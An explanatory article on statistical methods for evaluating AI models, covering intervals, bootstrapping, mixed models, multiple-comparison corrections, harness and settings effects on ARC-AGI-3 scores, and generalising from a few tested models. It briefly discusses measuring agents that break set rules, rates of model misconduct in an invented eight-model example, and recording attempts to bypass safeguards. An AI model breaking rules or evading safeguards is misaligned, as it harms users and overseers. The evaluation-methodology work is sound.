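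| Bayesian model | A prior distribution, and a correct description of how the scores arise |
| Mixed model | Task difficulties with a particular distribution, usually normal, and a term for every source of variation that matters |

Suppose a model solves 19 of 20 independent tasks. The normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 85% to 105%, which is impossible at the upper end and too optimistic at the lower. (At 20 out of 20 it would shrink to a single point.) The error arises because the formula uses the standard error at the observed score, where there is little room for variation. The Wilson interval instead collects every true success rate *p* that could plausibly have produced the observed score, using the standard error that each *p* implies:

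$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For a score of 19 out of 20, the interval runs from 76% to 99%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely gives almost the same range.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 success rates, generated 200 data sets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. Intervals from the normal approximation and the bootstrap missed it too often in small samples, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level at every size. When questions came in clusters, even the clustered version of the normal approximation missed the true rate too often in small samples, and only a Bayesian model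 that included the clusters worked at every size.

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their title suggests. They accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Miller's formulas are for benchmarks with many. In practice, the dispute is about benchmarks of intermediate size. When tasks are clustered, the relevant sample size is the number of clusters, so the invented comparison has 30 units, not 120. A common correction replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger multiplier from the *t*-distribution, which is 2.05 for 30 families. This widens the interval to −1.4 to 15.4 but does not change the conclusion.

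#### The bootstrap

A bootstrap of benchmark scores redraws the observed results with replacement. It is popular for unusual measures because it needs no formula. Miller considers it unnecessary for a plain average over many questions. For small samples, Arawjo (2026) strongly advises against it in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. In simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 tasks, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting, and on paired pass-or-fail data no variant reached its stated confidence level even at 100 tasks. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, held its stated level on graded scores, but its intervals became wider than necessary as the sample grew. A small sample may contain no rare, hard tasks, and resampling can't add them.

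Resampling the wrong unit causes a separate error. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) criticises evaluations of computer-use agents for resampling individual attempts as if they were independent. It proposes drawing scenarios first, then environment settings within each scenario, then attempts within each setting. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this hierarchical bootstrap from the cluster bootstrap, which draws whole groups and keeps everything inside them. The hierarchical bootstrap gives wider intervals because it also resamples within each group. For A and B, a cluster bootstrap would draw 30 families with replacement and keep all four tasks and both models' trials in each, so that the comparison stays paired.

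#### Two answers for paired pass-or-fail data

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model for comparing two models on the same few questions. Arawjo found that a much simpler method from 2012, the Bonett–Price interval, did better in the worst cases and produced fewer false positives. This method adds two imaginary questions to the data, one that only the first model answers correctly and one that only the second does, and then applies the usual formula.

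Suppose a pilot tests models A and B once on each of 30 unrelated tasks. A alone solves six tasks, B alone solves one, and the models do equally well on the other 23, so A leads by 16.7 percentage points. The normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.4 to 32.9 points, which excludes zero. The Bonett–Price method adds two imaginary tasks, one solved only by A and one solved only by B, and gives an interval of −1.9 to 33.2. The evidence that A is better is weak, because adding two tasks is enough to bring zero into the interval.

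The two simulation studies measured somewhat different things. Bowyer and colleagues averaged over many possible success rates, which they drew from the same distribution that their Bayesian model uses as its prior. This favours that model, but they also tested mismatched priors and report that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation. Arawjo also examined the worst case and included samples drawn from real benchmark results. For a plain paired comparison of passes and failures, Bonett–Price has the better evidence. However, the basic method assumes independent tasks with one trial each, so it doesn't fit the full comparison of A and B, where tasks come in families and have five trials each. Arawjo's software includes an adaptation for repeated trials, but Arawjo leaves validating it to future work.

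#### Mixed models

A generalised linear mixed model describes every trial at once. For the invented comparison, it could be

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{pass}) = \beta_{\text{model}} + u_{\text{family}} + v_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{model, family}} + r_{\text{model, task}}$$

The logit turns a probability into a number without upper or lower limits. The first term is the model's ability, which the evaluators want to know. The next two represent how hard each family and task is for both models. The last two allow a family or task to suit one model better than the other. All except the first are random effects, meaning that the analysis treats each as a draw from a normal distribution whose width it estimates.

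Keller and colleagues found that such statistical models gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did, with similar estimates of the scores. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data, according to NIST. Evaluators can also use the results to see patterns that are lost in an average. On two BIG-Bench Hard tests, one about small tables of data and one about formal logic, the language models averaged about 83%. Their results varied more between questions on the tables test, and more between repeated trials of the same question on the logic test. An evaluator who wanted more precision would therefore gain more from adding questions to the tables test and trials to the logic test.

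*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, compared four approaches: naive intervals, a bootstrap over items, a cluster bootstrap, and a Bayesian version of the mixed model. The first two, which ignored the grouping of the data, gave biased estimates and could show differences that weren't there. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted considerably when there was less data. On an agentic benchmark, the Bayesian model's estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This is good evidence that the estimates were stable, but it doesn't show that they were accurate, because a prior steadies estimates even when it is wrong.

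*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges that prior knowledge about performance can be difficult to express as a distribution, and that Bayesian models can be harder to fit than a bootstrap is to run. Bowyer and colleagues argue that the computing expense is negligible compared with the expense of building and running a benchmark.

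A more serious risk is leaving a term out of the mixed model. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compared how often criticisms by the top-rated human reviewer and by GPT-5.2 were correct. Comparing the averages for each paper gave a *p*-value of 0.046, while a mixed model of the same data gave one below 0.001. (A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if no real difference exists.) The researchers attribute the stronger result to the mixed model's greater power, since it uses every criticism separately. But their model included a term for how easy each paper was and left out the equivalent of *w* above, a term for how the gap between the reviewers varied from paper to paper. If that gap varies, omitting the term makes the result look more certain than it is. For A and B, a mixed model without *w* would make the same error as the second row in the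 table of intervals. When two methods disagree this much, the more cautious figure should be at least as prominent as the other.

#### Intervals around biased grades

All of these methods assume the grades are correct. Arawjo simulated comparisons in which two conditions were equally good by human standards but an LLM judge was biased. On five-point scores, false positives were most common when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several standard measures, a level researchers usually call almost perfect. One plausible reason is that a consistent judge adds too little noise to hide its bias, so even a small bias produces a statistically significant difference. Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, the correction that combines many machine grades with a random sample of human ones. The accompanying software requires at least 15 human labels to apply it.

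### Many comparisons at once

A 5% false-positive rate applies to a single comparison. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly by chance. Arawjo's example of eight models with five prompts each has 40 combinations and 780 pairs, about 39 of which would differ significantly by chance if all the combinations were equally good.

Corrections for multiple comparisons control either the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive in the set of comparisons, or the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Suppose evaluators compare a new model with five older ones and get *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.300.

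- Without correction, four of the five differences are significant at the 5% level.
- Bonferroni's correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so only values up to 0.010 count, and one difference survives.
- Holm's correction also controls the family-wise rate but relaxes as it goes. It compares the smallest value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Two differences survive.
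- The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It finds the largest value that lies below its rank times 0.05/5, and accepts it and all smaller ones. Three survive.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) used Holm's correction for results on five models, together with a bootstrap that resampled whole tasks. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied Benjamini–Hochberg to its main tests and reported the others, uncorrected, as exploratory. That division is reasonable if the researchers choose the main tests before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose whichever tests came out well.

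Comparisons between models on one benchmark overlap heavily, because each model appears in many pairs and all pairs share the same tasks. Bonferroni's correction ignores this overlap and is stricter than necessary. For evaluations with at least 30 tasks, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which resamples the data to estimate how strongly the tests are correlated. For intervals, Arawjo recommends widening all of them with the Šidák correction, so that the stated confidence level applies to the whole set. With 45 pairs, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 3.3, and the interval for A's lead over B would be roughly −6 to 20 points. Evaluators who care about only a few comparisons should name them in advance and correct for those alone.

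### What the error bars show

Many published charts draw error bars that extend one standard error to each side of the score. Arawjo's post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* explains that such a bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, yet people tend to read it as near certainty. A 95% interval is about twice as wide. Of the developers and evaluators whose charts the post examines, only METR drew 95% intervals and labelled them. Scale AI called the bars on its leaderboard a "range". Anthropic wrote in a caption for some recent results that the bars came from bootstrap sampling within problems, but didn't give a confidence level. If that means resampling only the trials, the bars show the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

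Even correctly calculated error bars are a poor guide to whether two models differ. If the bars showed one standard error, A's would run from 58.3% to 65.7% and B's from 51.3% to 58.7%. They would barely overlap, and many readers would take A's lead as established. If the bars showed 95% intervals instead, they would overlap from 54.8% to 62.2%, and many readers would conclude that there is no difference. Neither chart shows the correlation between the two models' results or the grouping of the tasks.

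*Don't Pass@k* recommends declaring a difference only when the two models' intervals don't overlap. This rule rarely gives a false alarm, but it misses many real differences. If the 95% intervals of two independent scores just touch, the *p*-value is about 0.006, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. For A and B, the lead would have to be 14.3 points under this rule, compared with 8.1 under the paired and clustered analysis. A chart comparing two models should therefore plot the difference with its own interval, and state the confidence level and whether the interval covers new tasks or only new trials.

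## What must be held constant when models are compared?

If Model A ran with a better prompt or more attempts than Model B, the evaluators can't credit its seven-point lead to the model, even if they tested enough new task families to rule out luck. When the model and its test conditions change together, their effects are confounded, meaning that evaluators can't separate them using the scores. Adding tasks doesn't help, because A has the same advantage on each new one.

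Evaluators can hold everything constant except the model, but the same setting may suit one model and hamper another. They therefore first need to know how each part of the test setup can affect a score.

### How each setting moves a score

One model name can cover several versions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 scores from an internal build instead of the public one.

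Providers can also serve the same model version in different ways. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a faulty chat template or a bug in the serving software can weaken a model in ways that don't show up in an average score. It advises evaluators to run a few tasks first and compare the results with published ones. A mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault, because the published results may come from a different test setup.

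Some requests fail altogether. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tasks that a model doesn't finish count as wrong, according to the notes on the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that timeouts are more common at higher reasoning levels, so this rule can lower the scores of the models that reason longest. Suppose 30 of Model B's 600 trials had timed out. Its 330 successes would be 55% of all trials but 58% of those that finished, and A's lead would shrink from seven points to four. The 58% may overstate B's ability, because hard tasks are probably more likely to time out. Evaluators should retry failed requests by the same rule for both models and report how many never finished.

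Prompt wording matters more in some evaluations than in others. It made little difference to Messing's safety ratings, but Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that rewording a request without changing its meaning can make an AI agent fail. Default prompts can also change between rounds of testing. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to an update of the benchmark's default prompt that invites models to carry notes forward. Scores from before and after such a change may not be comparable, even if the harness keeps the same name.

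Tools let a model do things it couldn't do by reasoning alone. When ARC Prize let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run code in a harness called PRO-LONG, the model wrote its own programs for each game, including a maze solver and a program that modelled moving patrols. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The results also aren't comparable with ARC Prize's human scores, because the people had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

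The software between a model and its tools can also affect results. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra controlled robotic arms that had to stand three bottles upright. Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in 10 of 10 with a modified version, under the same limit on model calls. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the median time also fell from 16.6 to 4 minutes.

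More reasoning effort generally raises a score, so a model tested at a lower effort level may look weaker than it is. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives an ARC-AGI-3 score of 30.2% at High effort. It gives no score at Max because the testing window was short. Models should also be tested at a level that readers can use. After the launch of Astra, OpenAI's published score for its older model GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. TNW reports that the higher figure reflects a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't offer commercially.

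Giving one model more attempts than another can reverse their ranking. If a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, Model B would score about 66% with two attempts per task, more than Model A's 62% with one.

A limit on tokens or money ends some attempts before the model has finished. ARC Prize states a cap of $10,000 per run, but each of the twelve Astra runs it published cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. A stated cap therefore does not prove that the cap was applied to a particular run.

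Safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, can make a model refuse a task it could do. In a capability evaluation on hacking or biology, the refusal counts as a failure. The International Network asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on, the reason for that choice, and any attempt to bypass them.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the model's use of actions with a human baseline, so a score of 62.7% does not mean the model solved 62.7% of the games.

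In September 2026, ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses on the benchmark's Semi-Private set, whose tasks it doesn't publish. The Standard harness gives models from all providers the same minimal interface. A model gets all the information it needs to play, but it has to decide what to preserve in visible notes. Astra wrote its notes in its own terse shorthand, recording positions, rules and planned moves.

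The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. The model's hidden reasoning carries over from one request to the next, and when a conversation grows long, compaction replaces older material with a summary. ARC Prize published these scores and costs:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
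| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs that differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. With effort held constant, the Provider Adapter adds 35.9 points at max effort and 45.1 at high effort. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, but chance is unlikely to produce gaps that large. When it tested Opus 4.8, ARC Prize reported that the Semi-Private set had 55 games. If each game scores between 0 and 1, the standard error of the 62.7% is at most about 6.5 points. The small differences within the right-hand column could easily be due to chance.

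The harness also changes the effect of reasoning effort. Raising effort from low to max adds 45 points on the Standard harness but less than one point on the Provider Adapter, where there is almost no room to improve. Max effort was also the cheapest setting on both harnesses, perhaps because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns.

The 62.7% figure allows a comparison between Astra and other providers' models when all use the same minimal interface. The 99.9% figure measures how well Astra plays when it uses the context management that OpenAI built for it. Any developer can switch those features on, so the second figure is also relevant to people who use the model.

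Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Many reports, including one by TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run on the Standard harness. That gap is 92 points, but it is only 55 when both models run on the Standard harness. The other 37 points come from changing Astra's harness and effort. ARC Prize has promised to label the harness on its leaderboard, but its *Results* lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in one column without naming a harness for either.

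### Identical settings or each model's best?

OpenAI objected to the common harness in July 2026. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to continue from a summary, and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. OpenAI objects that a harness without these features measures a way of working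 that the model wasn't trained for and customers don't use.

In its defence, ARC Prize argues that the benchmark should measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built a system around it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet has partly conceded. He rules out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any user of a provider's interface can choose. He admits that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", which he finds acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

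Chollet's rule deals with the worst abuse of "best settings", a harness that already contains part of the solution. The comparison can still be unfair, because one developer may have better general features or may have spent longer looking for the right ones. We can't tell from the headline scores whether Sol or Opus 5 is better at the games, because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games with OpenAI's own settings, while Opus 5's 30.2% came from the Semi-Private games at High effort only.

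Identical settings can also be unfair to one model. According to The Decoder, one point in dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the common harness put Sol at a disadvantage relative to Anthropic's model.

The right approach depends on the claim. A company choosing a model for its product needs scores with the features it will switch on. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities also needs each model's best settings, since a poor prompt could hide what the model can do. A claim that one model is better than another at deciding what to remember requires the common harness, because the Provider Adapter does part of that work.

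The International Network similarly holds that evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but that how strictly they standardise prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. This distinction makes sense because tailoring a prompt to a model may reveal an ability it really has, while tailoring the rubric only changes what counts as success.

When settings vary between models, evaluators can still put equal effort into choosing them. They can try the same number of prompts on each model, allow the same time and money for tuning, and decide in advance which features count as general.

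### Tuning on one set of tasks and reporting on another

Capability elicitation is the search for settings that bring out a model's abilities. It creates a new problem if evaluators tune those settings on the same tasks whose results they report.

Suppose evaluators try ten prompts on Model A, running each prompt once on all 120 tasks, and the prompts are equally good. The ten scores will still differ because results vary from trial to trial. Their standard deviation will be about 2.8 points, and the highest will on average be about 4.3 points above the model's true score. If the true score is 62% and the evaluators report the highest score, they would report about 66%. If they tried only one prompt on Model B, A's lead would grow from 7 points to about 11.

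Tuning can also put knowledge of particular tasks into the harness. The Decoder describes tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the high score measured how well the harness fitted one game.

The remedy in the International Network's guide is to divide the tasks into three sets that don't overlap:

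- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, for trying things by hand and reading the outputs;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically the remaining 20–30%, which the evaluators don't look at until they have finished tuning and use only for the reported score.

Evaluators should also record every setting they tried and why they rejected the ones they didn't use. Without that list, a reader can't tell how many prompts they tried before choosing the final one.

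For models A and B, the evaluators should divide the tasks by family, because a trick learned on one task could raise the score on a task from the same family in another set. Of the 30 families, one could go to the exploratory set, 22 to the tuning set and 7 to the evaluation set. But that would leave only 28 tasks for the final comparison. The standard error of A's lead would be about 8.6 points, so a seven-point lead would be very weak evidence that A is better. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the first two sets usually matters more. Tuning on five families and keeping 24 for the evaluation would reduce the standard error to 4.6 points.

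Sometimes the tested model does the tuning itself. Laurente-Ticong reports on a simulated-robot benchmark, from the company Artificial Analysis, in which every model had the same amount of practice. Each had five practice runs per task to develop strategies and save instructions. The scored runs used new scenes with different room layouts and lighting, so no model could score well just by memorising a room.

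### Two models on two harnesses

Evaluators who can't decide between two harnesses can run both models on each. Suppose Harness 1 discards earlier reasoning, Harness 2 keeps it, and two hypothetical models score as follows.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Gain from Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 66% | 4 |
| Model B | 55% | 69% | 14 |
| A's lead | 7 | −3 | −10 |

Harness 2 raises both models' scores, but it raises B's by 10 points more than A's. This difference in gains is an interaction. Without it, A's lead would be the same on both harnesses, and one number could describe it. Here, A is seven points ahead on harness 1 and three points behind on harness 2, so which model is better depends on the harness, and A's average lead of two points would be a poor summary.

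The table also contains two confounded comparisons. An evaluator who ran A only on Harness 1 and B only on Harness 2 would report that B leads by 7 points, while one who swapped the harnesses would report that A leads by 11.

An interaction takes more data to estimate than a single lead, because it is the difference between two leads that are each uncertain. Each lead has a standard error of about 4.1 points after clustering. If the two leads vary independently, the interaction has a standard error of 5.8 points and an interval of roughly −21 to 1, which includes zero. If they have a correlation of 0.5, because some families favour the same model on both harnesses, the interval is about −18 to −2. Evaluators should therefore calculate the interaction on each task and cluster its standard error by family. A lead that is significant on one harness but not on the other isn't enough to show an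 interaction, since this can happen when the two leads are almost equal.

The maximum possible score can also create an interaction between model and harness. A model that already scores 97% can gain at most three percentage points from a better harness.

Published figures don't complete such a table for Astra and Sol. Both models have Semi-Private scores on the Standard harness, but only Astra has one on the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol can't fill the gap because it comes from the public games, and Sol's scores on the two sets differed even with the same official harness (13.3% and 7.8%).

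### When nothing changes but the run

Identical settings don't guarantee identical outputs, even at temperature zero. The International Network gives batching as one cause, where a provider's server processes several requests together. The make-up of a batch can affect the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round their results, a different order can give a slightly different total. If the model's two most probable next words are almost tied, this small difference can swap them, and the model then continues from the swapped word. Setting a seed doesn't prevent this, because a seed fixes only the random draws.

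Agents have more opportunities to diverge, because a different search early on may lead to different files and a different plan. A team at Princeton studied this in 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and five runs of each task. Princeton University's comment describes twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs end in the same result, take similar steps and use similar resources.
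- Robustness covers how well an agent copes with technical faults, changes in its environment and reworded instructions.
- Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates the tasks it will solve from those it will fail.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks set rules, and how much harm results.

Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. Agents often handled real faults well, such as a service timing out, but failed when someone phrased the instructions differently. Most couldn't predict which tasks they would get wrong. These findings are preliminary and come from a limited set of benchmarks, and newer models such as Astra could behave differently.

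The distinction between accuracy and consistency also applies to the invented models. Two attempts by Model A at the same task end differently about 19% of the time, but they would differ 47% of the time if A had a 62% chance of success on every task. A's failures are therefore mostly on particular tasks, which evaluators can find and study. If an agent had the same accuracy but a figure near 47%, knowing which tasks it had failed before would hardly help predict which it would fail next.

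Errors in a benchmark can distort these measures more than they distort accuracy. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, some answer keys were wrong, so an agent that confidently solved such a task looked overconfident. When the Princeton team used only tasks with verified answers, predictability improved for nearly all agents.

When researchers rerun a published evaluation, something other than the run has usually changed as well. In the studies that Angermeir and colleagues repeated, the models had changed. OpenAI was able to find out why Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3 because the harness was public and OpenAI could read the model's attempts.

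OpenAI's launch figures for Astra are an example of what happens without such a record. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that five of them changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the FrontierMath benchmark went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few points, depending on the checkpoint (the saved version of the model), the scaffold (the harness) and the run. Only the variation between runs is statistical noise, because the checkpoint and scaffold are test conditions that OpenAI could have recorded. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who says that scores routinely shift in the hours before a launch, suggests that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

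### The record that a rerun needs

The International Network asks evaluators to keep full logs along with the model version, provider, code commit and settings. A code commit is a saved state of the code with its own identifier, so others can retrieve the exact version that ran. The record for the invented comparison could contain the following.

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact dated version, not a name that the provider can redirect to a newer one |
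| Provider | Company and interface used, context length, and numerical precision if known |
| Dates | Start and end of every trial, and any date that the template inserts into the prompt |
| Code | Commits of the harness, tasks and grader, and a saved copy of the environment |
| Prompts | Full text after the software has filled in the template |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, temperature, attempts, token and cost limits, tools, safeguards |
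| Memory | What the harness keeps, summarises or deletes between requests |
| Seeds | For the order of tasks and answers, and for the model's sampling where the provider allows it |
| Failures | Timeouts, retries, unreadable replies, and how each affected the score |
| Logs | Every input, output and tool reply, and the judge's prompts and verdicts |
| Purpose | Whether the run was for debugging, tuning or the final result |

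Evaluators should have a program record these entries during the run, because people forget settings they left at their defaults, and a software update can change those defaults.

Some parts of a run can't be inspected or repeated. ARC Prize publishes its harness code, model configurations and replays of individual games, but it keeps the Semi-Private tasks secret so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders can rerun only the public games. With the Provider Adapter, even ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that carries over between requests, whereas the notes on the Standard harness are readable. A provider may also withdraw the model, as happened in Sarkar's study, but anyone with the stored outputs can still regrade them and recompute the score.

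## What can a handful of tested models show about models in general?

In the invented comparison, Model A scored higher than Model B on the capability tasks, and the judge flagged six of A's transcripts and none of B's. Even if both differences are real, they are very weak evidence that more capable models misbehave more. If capability and misconduct were unrelated, the more capable of two models would still have the higher misconduct rate about half the time.

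Evaluators can support the claim that model A beats model B by testing both on enough tasks. Claims such as "models of this kind do X" and "newer models do more of X" also cover models that nobody tested, so they need an uncertainty interval over models. The width of that interval depends mainly on how many models the evaluators tested and how much those models differ.

### Eight models, 8,000 runs

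Suppose eight models from three fictional developers each complete the same 1,000 scenarios once, and a judge that makes no mistakes counts the runs with misconduct.

| Order of release | Developer | Runs with misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 4% |
| 2 | X | 2% |
| 3 | Y | 9% |
| 4 | X | 6% |
| 5 | Y | 16% |
| 6 | Y | 12% |
| 7 | Z | 30% |
| 8 | Z | 21% |

The models misbehaved in 1,000 of the 8,000 runs, or 12.5%. If we pool the runs and treat them as independent, the 95% interval is 11.8% to 13.2%. Only one of the eight models has a rate in that range.

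The sample size for a claim about models of this kind is eight. The eight rates have a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points, so the standard error of their average is 9.5/√8, or 3.3 points. With so few observations, the multiplier from the *t*-distribution is 2.36 instead of 1.96, and the interval is 4.6% to 20.4%, about eleven times as wide as the pooled interval.

Even unlimited scenarios per model would only shrink the interval over models from 15.8 points wide to 15.7, because almost all the spread comes from real differences between the models. It would be better to use the same 8,000 runs to test 16 models on 500 scenarios each. If the new models differed as much as the old ones, the interval would be about 10 points wide.

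Even the wider interval only describes the average. A ninth model could have a rate from 0% to about 36%, and that range is rough because the calculation assumes normally distributed rates.

The same problem affects trends. A straight line through the eight rates rises by 3.3 points per release. If we count only the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios, the interval for that slope is 3.0 to 3.6 points. If we also count how far the models scatter around the line, the interval widens to 1.3 to 5.3 points. Without the two newest models, the slope falls to 2.3 points and its interval reaches zero.

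### Crossed random effects

A mixed model can handle the uncertainty from tasks and from models together. In the mixed model for A and B, each model had a fixed term, because the question was about those two. For a claim about models in general, the model term becomes a random effect too:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{misconduct}) = \beta_0 + a_{\text{model}} + v_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{model, task}}$$

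Here β₀ is the general level, *a* is how prone a model is to misconduct, *v* is how strongly a task elicits it from every model, and *w* is how strongly a task elicits it from one model in particular. Model and task effects are crossed because every model attempts every task. Tasks are nested within families because each task belongs to only one family.

If we work with plain rates instead of logits, the variance of the average over *M* models and *T* tasks is approximately

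$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{MT}$$

The last term also includes random variation between trials. If 30% of the variance within each model's results comes from scenarios that tempt every model, the three terms are about 11.1, 0.3 and 0.1 squared percentage points. Adding scenarios reduces only the last two, which together make up about 3% of the total.

Keller and colleagues estimated generalised accuracy for 22 models. Their estimates extend to new test items, but not to new models. A claim about a 23rd model would need an additional random effect for models. *HiBayES*, an open-source package that accompanies *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, fits hierarchical models to evaluation data.

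Whatever software is used, eight rates give only a rough estimate of how much models differ. The 95% interval for the standard deviation across models runs from about 6 to 19 points, and a Bayesian analysis of so few models would depend heavily on its prior.

### Models from one developer

Models from one developer often share training data, training methods and safety rules, and some are versions of the same pretrained network. Testing a second model from the same developer therefore usually adds less information than testing one from a different developer, just as a second task from the same family adds less than a task from a new family.

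In the invented table, the average rates are 4% for Developer X, 12.3% for Y and 25.5% for Z. If we treat developers as the independent units, we have three observations, and the interval for the average runs from below zero to 41%. This is an extreme case, and grouping models by developer would matter much less if every developer had some models with low rates and some with high ones.

The trend has the same weakness. The rates go from 4% to 2% to 6% for Developer X, from 9% to 16% to 12% for Y, and from 30% to 21% for Z. If we compare each model only with others from its own developer, the rise shrinks to 0.6 points per release, with an interval of −3.1 to 4.3. Newer models may not misbehave more than older ones, and the overall rise may appear only because Developer Z, whose models misbehave often, released its first model late.

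Evaluators can check whether a conclusion depends on one developer by leaving out one developer's models at a time and repeating the analysis. If it does, they should say so.

### Which models do the tested ones represent?

An interval over models assumes that the tested models are a sample from some population. Evaluators usually test a convenience sample, the models they can access and afford. They may include three sizes of one open model because the files are free, and leave out an expensive model that many people use. The formula still returns an interval, but it is unclear what population of models the average describes.

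It is better to define the population of models first, for example every model released to the public in 2026 that scores above a stated threshold, and then test all of them or a random sample. If that isn't possible, evaluators can report each model's rate, explain why they chose those models, and limit their claims to them.

#### When the models are a census

An evaluator might object that eight models need no interval over models if they are the only eight frontier models in existence. This is correct for a claim about those eight. Statisticians have a correction for samples that make up a large part of their population, which multiplies the standard error by approximately

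$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{M}{N}}$$

Here *N* is the number of models in the population. If the evaluators had picked eight of ten frontier models at random, the interval of 4.6% to 20.4% would shrink to 9.0% to 16.0%. If there were only eight frontier models and they had tested them all, the choice of models would add no uncertainty, and only the uncertainty from tasks, trials and grading would remain.

The census argument holds if the evaluators fixed the list of models by a stated rule and date, tested every model on it, and limit their claim to those models. That is enough for a regulator who asks how often the models on sale today misbehave. The argument fails if the claim is about next year's models or about what a training method tends to produce, because today's models are then only part of a larger group.

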